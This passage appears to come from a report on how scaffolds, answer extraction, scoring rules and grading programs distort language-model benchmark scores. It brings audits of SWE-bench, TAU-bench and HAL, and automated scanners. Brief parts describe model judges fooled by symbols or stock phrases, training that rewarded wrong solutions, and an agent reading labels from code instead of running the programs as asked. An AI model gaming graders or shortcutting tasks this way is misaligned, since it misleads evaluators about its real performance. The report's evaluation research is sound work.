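The systems also ranked differently as chatbots than through their APIs, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where the systems scored within about four points of each other, but 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent. API scores are therefore a poor guide to how chatbots rank when their scores are close.

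Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulated versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. This reduced the average absolute gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning affected one of eight comparisons. The cause of the gap remains unclear, partly because outsiders can't confirm that a chatbot and an API use the same version of a model.

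Scores for the same open model can differ between APIs. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies returned empty or incomplete answers. At another company, a model performed the same at all three reasoning levels because the reasoning setting never reached it.

### Should everyone use the same scaffold?

Switching scaffolds can change which leading model scores higher. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares scores from Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, with scores from OpenAI's Codex and developers' published scores.

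| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not given | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by about 6 points when both use Terminus-2, but trails it by about 4 in the scores their developers report. Codex raises the score of the smallest GPT model by almost 15 points and that of the largest by only 4.

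If each developer builds its own scaffold, a model may score higher because its scaffold is better software or was tuned more to the benchmark. A standard scaffold removes this explanation for a gap between models. Epoch AI considers a simple shared scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do.

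The argument against a standard scaffold is that, like a standard prompt, it may suit one model better than another, and customers will use the model with a product's scaffold anyway. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept comparisons with a standard scaffold but want evaluators to publish its details or test several scaffolds. They ran three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. This design favours their argument, because they chose models with similar scores and built scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate.

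Other evidence on how much scaffolds affect scores is mixed. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded a gap of nearly 48 points for one model between two scaffolds, but Dan and colleagues found gaps of only 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points when they tested three models with three scaffolds each. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, compared how long a task two models could complete and reports no significant advantage for either product over METR's own general-purpose scaffolds.

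A scaffold can also greatly change how many tokens a model uses without changing its score much. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that scores differed by at most 8 points between three scaffolds, and most of these differences were within the range of chance. But one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) show that the reliability of scores depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. They estimated reliability from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that more of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the figure for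 models by less than 0.1, because they would still use the same few scaffolds. The estimates for models are imprecise, since most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds.

For someone choosing a product, the right thing to test is the model and scaffold together. A claim about the model alone needs results from several scaffolds, preferably including the developer's own. A single standard scaffold costs less to run, but it supports a narrower claim and needs a version number. When Epoch AI changed the scaffold, environments and token limits in its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's main graph now leaves out the earlier results by default.

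## Answer extraction and scoring rules

Benchmark descriptions often cover answer extraction and scoring with a phrase such as "exact match", but the scoring program follows several rules, and each one can change the score.

### How an extractor reads an answer

Suppose a question asks how much a bakery has left after selling 24 loaves at $2.50 each and paying $15 for flour. The answer key says 45, and the prompt tells the model to put its final answer after four hash signs. The model writes:

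```
24 loaves at $2.50 each bring in $60.00.
After paying $15.00 for flour, the bakery has $45.00.
#### $45.00
That is 75% of what it took in.
```

The extractor first searches for a pattern, here the hash signs followed by an amount, and captures "$45.00". It then normalises the captured text, or converts it to a standard form, because a direct comparison with the key, "45", would fail. Removing the dollar sign and ".00" gives "45", which matches the key.

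If the model leaves out the hash signs, the extractor needs a fallback, such as taking the last number in the text. Some extractors have several fallbacks. The one in *ABCD* (2026) looks for "answer is", then for "Answer:", then for the answer options, and then takes the last sentence. If it still has no answer, it picks one at random.

Taking the last number is also a reasonable rule, and some evaluations use only that. In the bakery example, though, it returns 75 and the model loses the mark. The hash-sign rule can fail too. If the model had written "#### 60 − 15 = 45", taking the first number after the marker would return 60, while the last-number rule would return 45.

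Units are harder to normalise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a program will treat as different unless someone has written a rule to convert them.

### Different scores from the same outputs

The table shows the rules behind the three GSM8K scores that Verma obtained from one saved set of Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 questions.

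| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign; otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The first two rules differ by only 2.5 points. The other 33 points come from the third rule, which often extracted a number from the middle of the working. Anyone who compared a few dozen of its results with the outputs would probably have noticed the problem. The full range shows how much scores can vary when nobody checks an extractor, but careful evaluators would probably disagree by much less. Verma also limited outputs to 512 tokens. In a separate run, that limit cut off 3 percent of the responses, so a few final answers were probably missing under all three rules.

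Published benchmarks have similar problems. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, took saved outputs from five small open models and scored them with the official code of eight benchmarks for models that read images. The code for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B).", the form Llama-3.2-11B usually used. Accepting both forms, and counting any answers that remained unreadable as wrong, raised the model's score from 44.8 to 74.3 percent.

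MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial products, comes with 13 versions of its scoring code. Eleven take the last matching letter in a response as the answer, and two take the first. A reasoning model that repeated the options before answering scored 78.4 percent when the code took the last letter and 68.9 percent when it took the first. The extractor found a letter in every response, so a count of extraction failures would not have revealed the problem. The gap between extractors reached 79.7 points on one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited.

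### How often extraction fails

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured extraction failures for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. The models were instructed to end with "Final answer:" and their answer. On mathematics problems, the extractor failed to extract an answer from more than 60 percent of Llama-3-70B's outputs and about 20 percent of Qwen3-32B's. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage, many medium-sized and large models had failure rates close to zero.

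The researchers also compared this extractor's scores with marks from a large language model, which agreed with human markers on 97.5 percent of 3,212 answers. They divided the difference into parsing errors, where the extractor found no answer, and matching errors, where it found one but the comparison with the answer key was incorrect.

| Model and task | Change in score (points) | From parsing | From matching |
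|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-1B, questions about a passage | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B, questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

A low extraction failure rate does not guarantee an accurate score. For example, if the extractor captures "B) Carbon dioxide" and the answer key lists "B", an exact comparison rejects a correct answer. On multiple-choice benchmarks, scoring errors lowered Qwen3-32B's rank among the 36 models by an average of almost 18 places.

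Failure rates also depend on the format the prompt asks for. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the parser couldn't read 60 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K answers in JSON, but it read all of them in YAML, another format for structured data. On a medical diagnosis test, however, the failure rates were 0.1 percent in JSON and 87 percent in YAML.

Simple extraction can also work well. In a manual check of 100 outputs per model, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that pattern matching was right at least 98 percent of the time for every model.

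### Number formats in other languages

MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems and their translations into ten languages, and researchers use it to compare a model's mathematical ability across languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) initially scored MGSM answers with an extractor published on Kaggle, a data science website. This extractor finds the word for "answer" in the relevant language, deletes all commas, takes the last number and removes any zeros at the end of a decimal.

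Those rules suit English number formats. French uses a comma for decimals, and a dot can separate thousands, so the extractor turns "2.000" (two thousand) into 2 and "45,00" (forty-five) into 4500. In Bengali, some models wrote their answers in Bengali numerals, which didn't match the answer key.

The researchers wrote a more flexible extractor and also corrected mistranslated and ambiguous questions. The table shows the effect of each change on accuracy.

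| Model and language | Original | New extractor only | Corrected questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4% | 91.2% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% |

GPT-5 originally scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. Both changes together reduced the gap to 1.2 points, or three questions. The change to answer extraction accounted for a little over half of GPT-5's improvement in French and almost all of Gemma's in Bengali. It made no difference to GPT-5's German score, which was lower because of faulty questions.

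The new extractor takes the last number in the response and drops two zeros after a comma or dot. This works on MGSM because every answer is a whole number, but Peter and colleagues warn that other tasks would need different rules.

### When there is no readable answer

Suppose a benchmark has n questions with k options each, and the extractor finds c correct answers and u unreadable ones. Three common policies give these scores:

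- Count unreadable answers as wrong: c / n
- Drop them from the total: c / (n − u)
- Pick a random option for each: (c + u/k) / n, on average

With 100 four-option questions, 60 correct answers and 20 unreadable ones, the scores are 60, 75 and 65 percent.

Dropping unreadable answers can bias the score because they are rarely a random sample. If a model tends to run out of space on hard questions, dropping those answers removes the hard questions from its test. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, counts unreadable answers as wrong and lists them so that readers can recalculate the score. Evaluators also need to distinguish a missing answer from an empty one. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an empty list is a valid response to an unanswerable question. Counting only the missing responses as zero lowered two models' scores.

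Some benchmarks instead choose the option whose spelling is closest to the response. In an example from Hasan and Lwowski, a model asked whether an industrial part was defective answered "The object is a nail." MMAD's scoring code matched this to "Yes", which happened to be the correct answer.

On MMAD's 1,670 questions, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6 percent with this rule and 44.4 percent when unreadable answers counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1 and 52.2 percent. The rule made no difference for the other three models, which always gave a letter.

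Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 of the unreadable responses without seeing the answer key. The model had chosen an option in only 23 percent of them, but the closest-option rule marked 72 percent as correct. Marking them all wrong would also have been inaccurate, because 17 percent gave the right answer in words.

### Matching rules and partial credit

Exact match rejects "Paris, France" if the key is "Paris". Prefix match requires only that the response begin with the key, so it accepts "Paris, France", but it also accepts "45" when the key is "4".

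The format of the answer key can also affect how models rank. *RankShift* (2026) compared scores for models that convert documents into structured text. One model fell from 2nd to 13th and another rose from 14th to 5th when the same outputs were compared with a version of the correct text in a different format.

Partial credit can reverse a ranking as well. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 answers fully right and the rest wrong, while another gets 50 fully right and 30 half right. The first model leads 60 to 50 percent without partial credit but trails 60 to 65 percent with it. Some scoring rules also treat a refusal differently from an error. For SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a grader with a "not attempted" category for responses indicating that the model can't answer.

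### Option probabilities and written answers

Comparing the probabilities of the option letters avoids extraction and always produces an answer, even if the model would otherwise have written something else. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.6 percent, the other letters 0.4 percent together, and everything else 99 percent. The scorer typically divides each option's probability by the total for all the options, so B gets 60 percent.

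Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, use "option mass" for the total probability a model gives to the answer options, and treat a value below one half as a warning. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. Three Qwen3 models usually began by answering the quoted question instead, and the forecasts the scorer calculated were no better than chance. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the option mass rose and the forecasts improved. But a low option mass doesn't always make a score useless. In another test, the rescaled probabilities of "True" and "False" still helped separate right from wrong answers, although their total before rescaling was tiny.

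Verma found that a mismatch between prompt and scorer can be just as damaging. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B scored 75.2 and 77.2 percent with written answers, and 75.8 percent with option probabilities after a plain prompt. With chat formatting, the option-probability score fell to 21.1 percent, below chance, because the model didn't reliably put the letter in the position the scorer checked. The corresponding gap between methods was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no standard correction would work for every model.

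Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 models on MMLU. The average score was 39.9 percent when the answer was taken from option probabilities and 62.0 percent when it was taken from the model's written response. Reasoning before answering explains little of this difference, because the average was still 59.4 percent when the prompt asked for only the final answer.

### Should a badly formatted answer count as wrong?

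BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks, originally marked a response wrong if no answer could be extracted from it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which introduces BenchHub, argues that these failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. The prompts told models to put the final answer in a box using a typesetting command. Extraction failed for 13 percent of Gemma-3-4B's responses in English and 98 percent in Korean, which suggests that the model had more trouble following the instruction in Korean.

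After the researchers improved the Korean extractor, its failure rate fell to about 1 percent. Readers could have learned almost nothing from the old score about whether Gemma's Korean answers were correct. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the old and new scores. The researchers also read 160 of the remaining failures and found a valid answer in only two, which is good evidence for counting those failures as wrong.

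Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues argue instead that following a format, though an important skill, shouldn't affect measurements of knowledge, mathematics or reading. Claude 3 Haiku's results in JSON and YAML support this view. A model's failure rate in one format is weak evidence of how well it follows instructions in general, and a test of that skill would need many formats.

Format matters to people whose software reads the answers automatically. A zero for the wrong format is fair when the stated criteria require a particular format, as PetriBench's prompts do. When the criteria mention only mathematics or knowledge, it is better to score the content and report format failures separately. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of unreadable answers and the scores under at least two rules.

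A format requirement can also change how a model works, as it did for the tool-using models. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning when forced to write JSON in a task about combining letters. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, models averaged 73.6 percent on GSM8K when they could reason first and 43.1 percent when they had to give only the final answer.

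### Patterns, small graders and model judges

Pattern matching takes little compute and is reproducible. The main alternatives are a model judge and a small model trained to compare answers with the key. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a grader with 210 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and compared it with much larger judges. The table shows how often each method's verdicts matched the study's reference marks.

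| Benchmark | Pattern matching | Small trained grader | Gemma-3-12B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| GPQA | 68.0% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SQuAD-v2 (questions about a passage) | 72.3% | 89.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH | 73.3% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 92.5% | 92.8% |

The small grader takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor. Training it took about 20 GPU-hours and a million marked examples, although 100,000 were enough for multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Training mattered more than size, since an untrained model almost three times as large agreed with the reference marks only 50.2 percent of the time on MMLU.

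The comparison favours the small grader because the same language model produced its training examples and the reference marks. The grader's lead on SQuAD-v2 may partly reflect that model's marking patterns. Differences of a point or less are too small to choose between methods, because the reference marks differed from human judgements 2.5 percent of the time.

Using the small grader only when pattern matching finds no answer takes less compute, but it raised agreement on multiple-choice questions only from 88.8 to 90.5 percent because it doesn't correct answers that pattern matching extracts incorrectly. The small grader alone reached 97.7 percent agreement.

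For mathematics, programs can check whether two expressions are equal. Huang and colleagues tested three such checkers and found that more than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86 percent of correct answers on average, and 78 percent on a harder set of problems. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved problems with more complicated answers. When a language model rechecked only the rejected answers, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98 percent of accepted answers were still correct.

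Model judges also make errors that pattern matching wouldn't. Huang and colleagues got some judges to accept empty characters and garbled text as correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such graders, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept 80.6 percent of wrong answers on average, and OpenAI's o1 to accept 6.0 percent. The risk is greatest in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever the grader rewards, but a blank or incomplete response in an ordinary evaluation might cause the same error.

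Using a language model to extract the answer, but not to score it, can limit these errors. In *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark about data that changes over time, GPT-5.4 converts each response into a fixed structure without seeing the correct values, and a program then compares the result with the key. People can check the extracted answers. MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, also uses a language model for extraction before it applies a closest-option rule. Hasan and Lwowski found that this rule added 10 points to a model's score when applied to the raw responses, but 0.9 points when the extraction step came first.

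## Test suites and grading programs

An answer key works for tasks that have one right answer. But a bug usually has several correct fixes, and an agent can often meet a customer's request in more than one way. Evaluations of these tasks use grading programs that run the submitted code or inspect the results of the agent's actions. The program is separate from the task description the agent reads, and it may require more than the description does, or less.

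### How grading programs work

SWE-bench and its successors grade an agent's bug fix by running the tests that the original programmers wrote for their own fix. The agent sees the bug report and the code but not the tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains.

TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, grades agents by comparing end states. In its airline tasks, an agent talks with a simulated customer and changes reservations in a database. The grader then resets the data, replays a reference list of actions, and compares the result with the database the agent left. The agent can take any route that leads to the same end state. Liu (2026) points out in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that when the reference actions only look things up, an agent that leaves the database untouched passes.

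Both kinds of grader can make two errors. A false rejection fails a submission that does what the task description asks, and a false acceptance passes one that doesn't. The standard for both errors is the description, not the tests or the reference solution. For example, failing a fix because it lacks a function with a certain name is correct if the description requires that name, but it is a false rejection if only the hidden tests use it.

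The two errors pull the score in opposite directions:

reported score = share of correct submissions − false rejections + false acceptances

Each term is a share of all submissions. If 10 percent of submissions wrongly fail and another 10 percent wrongly pass, the reported score is accurate. Rankings can still be wrong, because the errors may not affect every model equally.

### SWE-bench Verified

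The original SWE-bench contained many tests that could reject correct fixes. In one task, the agent gets a bug report that scikit-learn, a Python library, ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test requires the code to issue a warning with the exact wording that the programmers chose in a discussion the agent can't see.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three per task. They flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 percent for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped any task in which even one reviewer saw a serious flaw, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original set to 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so a larger share of easy tasks can't explain the whole increase.

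The screening missed many flaws, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6 percent of the 500) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these tasks. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of tasks.

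| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check functions the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. The description specifies diagrams that include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although that name is not in the description. A solution that draws the diagrams correctly but names its function differently fails with an import error before the tests begin.

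Tests that cover more than the task description often come from changes that fixed several bugs at once. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the description covers one fault in a function, but the tests also cover two others fixed in the same change. Models often made the requested fix and failed the tests for the other two faults.

The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with, which is 59.4 percent of those tasks and 16.4 percent of the 500 in the benchmark. Flawed tests are most likely to turn up among tasks that a model has trouble with. o3 solved the other 362 tasks consistently, so their tests can be passed. Those tests might still reject valid solutions that o3 didn't write, or accept wrong ones, and an audit of tasks that a model fails is poorly suited to finding either problem. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent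 for the benchmark, or 25 to 50 tasks.

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9 percent. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning referred to Django adding this parameter around version 4.1, so the model had apparently memorized the published code. Such a test separates models that have seen the published fix from those that haven't, so it can fail a model that fixes the bug correctly.

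### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random tasks from the new benchmark, done with help from Claude. The most common problem was false acceptance, where the tests pass an incorrect solution. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. Another task's tests were copied from a buggy version of the code. They require a check for whether 3 is absent from a list to return "false" even though the list doesn't contain 3, so a correct solution fails.

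In May 2026 the start-up Datacurve published a larger audit along with its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve chose 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ran 10 model configurations three times on each, and had a model judge whether each solution was correct. The tests wrongly rejected 24 percent of the solutions and wrongly accepted 8.5 percent, about a third in total.

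The 24 percent and 8.5 percent figures must be shares of all runs. If they were the error rates for correct and wrong solutions respectively, the overall error rate would lie between them and could not be a third. By Datacurve's count, the share of runs the agents solved was therefore 15.5 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests (24 minus 8.5).

No humans checked the judge's verdicts, so a judge that was too lenient would have overstated the false rejections. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in showing that a rival benchmark is unreliable. VentureBeat's article includes no response from Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the whole benchmark and found 15 to 24 percent of its tasks unsolvable. The commenter also reported the problem to the project and got no reply.

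OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro supports the general finding. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. A researcher, using AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

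The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. Tasks that the filter didn't flag received no closer review, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

Tests that come from existing projects are difficult to make fairer. SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each description so that agents know details such as function names. According to the LessWrong post, these lists often go much further and include details that the tests never check. The lists reduce false rejections but can lead to new false acceptances, because an agent can ignore the unchecked requirements and still pass.

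DeepSWE uses tasks and tests written from scratch, and the tests check what the program does instead of how its code is organised, as Epoch AI notes. Using its own judge, Datacurve found only 1.1 percent false rejections and 0.3 percent false acceptances, but the company was assessing its own product.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) recommends that leaderboards list the hidden requirements in their tests and report a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score could be much higher. An agent that solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 10 of the 82 flawed ones, would score 80 percent on the full set and 93 percent on the other 418 tasks.

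### When the grader never runs

A grading program can also be sound but never run. Liu found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tested nine models on TAU-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, HAL's own scaffold for many kinds of tasks. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall. Readers could easily have concluded that making an agent general-purpose greatly reduces its accuracy.

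TAU-bench computes a score only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human employee, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. If it has already transferred the customer, the grader runs. Otherwise, the simulated customer usually doesn't answer the closing message with the stop signal, so the grader never compares the databases and HAL records a score of zero.

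The grader ran in 98 percent of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51 percent of the Generalist's. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agent hadn't run out of steps.

Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's environment and applied its scoring rule, without rerunning any model. The Generalist's overall accuracy rose from 30 to 43 percent, which closed the gap. The table shows five of the nine models.

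| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, every episode graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |

The tie is an average across models with quite different results. The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, down from eight, and leads by 11 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each figure for the Generalist comes from only 40 to 82 episodes, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

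Most of the improvement came from tasks whose reference solution only looks things up. The benchmark passes an episode on these tasks as long as the agent leaves the database unchanged. Applying this lenient rule to both scaffolds is fair, but a pass doesn't show that the Generalist helped the customer. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 28 to 33 percent. The evidence is stronger for these tasks, because the agent's own actions include the required change in all 23 newly passing episodes, so the earlier failures were clearly false rejections.

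Liu found two other faults in HAL's data. TAU-bench's grader replays the reference actions in the environment the agent used, which adds them to the same log. As a result, 68 percent of the 2,334 public airline records list actions by the grader as if the agent had taken them. In 58 records the agent called no tools, but the log shows the complete reference solution. HAL's software also counted the cost of some model calls twice. One run appears on the leaderboard at $149.98 although its calls cost $74.99.

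Liu reported all three faults on September 3, 2026. The HAL team reproduced them and, by October 7, had added warnings to the leaderboard, including one that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The published scores and archived records were still unchanged on November 3. The first version of Liu's audit used a simpler rule to identify graded episodes and overlooked the grader's actions in 73 of the Generalist's episodes. Liu later corrected the error.

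A grader that never runs its tests can also pass every answer. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, studied GRPO, a training method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, keeps its tests inside a function called `check`. Fetanat later found that the code scorer used in some of the training defined this function but never called it. The short program below has the same fault.

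```python
def add(a, b):
    return a - b

def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(2, 3) == 5
```

The first function subtracts when it should add, but Python runs the file without an error because nothing calls `check`. Adding `check(add)` as the last line would run the test, and it would fail.

Fetanat found three more defects. The scorer never ran the tests for another benchmark, several analysis scripts counted a solution as correct if it passed more than half its tests, and a submission could return an object that equals any expected value. All four defects could only cause wrong solutions to pass, so the affected scores were too high. Fetanat fixed them but withheld the corrected scores, because a later version of the scorer gave zero to problems whose tests it couldn't safely extract, and the saved results predate that version. The study also excludes the models trained with the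 faulty scorer, because the scorer had rewarded them for wrong solutions.

### Re-grading with a new version

Benchmark developers often correct their graders after publishing scores. Tau2-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, has a command that applies the current grader to saved runs, so old and new results stay comparable. Liu used this command to re-grade public files with four versions of the software.

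The developers announced one of these changes, a set of corrections to the grader for banking tasks, and warned that scores from before and after it weren't comparable. In Liu's re-grading, the corrections turned no passes into failures, but they raised some models' scores more than others, which moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Another version changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The list of changes included the corrections but not whether scores were still comparable. When Liu re-graded 800 saved conversations, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched order. Both sets of scores were based on published criteria, but on different versions.

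The third case was a bug in how the re-grading program detects "solo" mode, which some telecom runs use. The program checks for the name of one agent, but four files came from a closely related agent with a different name. The program therefore rebuilt the environment without the tools that normally belong to the customer, and every action with those tools failed. It printed a warning each time but continued, producing scores 59 to 82 points too low. As of November 3, the maintainers had not replied to Liu's report or adopted an outside programmer's proposed fix.

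Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the results don't show how common these faults are. But many agent benchmarks grade only after a conversation ends, and many keep old scores after the grader changes. Re-grading old runs is still better than comparing scores from different grader versions, if someone checks which verdicts changed and why.

### Finding faults in graders

Transcripts of agents' runs can reveal flaws in a benchmark, but a single transcript can be far too long for people to read in full. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find these flaws. They wrote instructions for four "scanners", each designed to detect one kind of flaw, and ran them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People then reviewed a sample of the flagged and unflagged transcripts.

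The table shows each scanner's F1 score and the share of confirmed flaws it found. F1 combines that share with precision, the share of flagged transcripts that have the flaw. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both shares are high.

| Flaw | Found by GPT-5.4 | F1 | Found by Sonnet 4.6 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 0.74 | 44% | 0.54 |
| The agent had access to the answer | 70% | 0.50 | 42% | 0.50 |
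| The task left out requirements for the answer | 25% | 0.30 | 45% | 0.37 |
| Tools or software failed | 74% | 0.27 | 17% | 0.14 |

GPT-5.4 found most of the tool failures, but judging by its F1 of 0.27, only about one in six of its flags was right. Agents' commands often fail, and the scanner often lacked the context to tell whether the benchmark's designers had intended the failures. The figures are also uncertain because the sample contained few confirmed flaws and the reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their judgments.

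Neither model found even half of the missing requirements, which cause many of the false rejections in SWE-bench. The scanners did catch some problems in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One task asks for the colour of a line in a graph, and the grader accepts "blue" but not "light blue" or the matching colour code. In another task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three programs and read the labels from the resulting graph, but it found the labels in the plotting code without running the programs.

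A scanner that finds nothing provides some reassurance if it has read enough transcripts. Suppose that 5 percent of transcripts contain a flaw and the scanner detects a share s of them. The chance that it flags none of n transcripts, apart from false alarms, is

(1 − 0.05 × s)ⁿ

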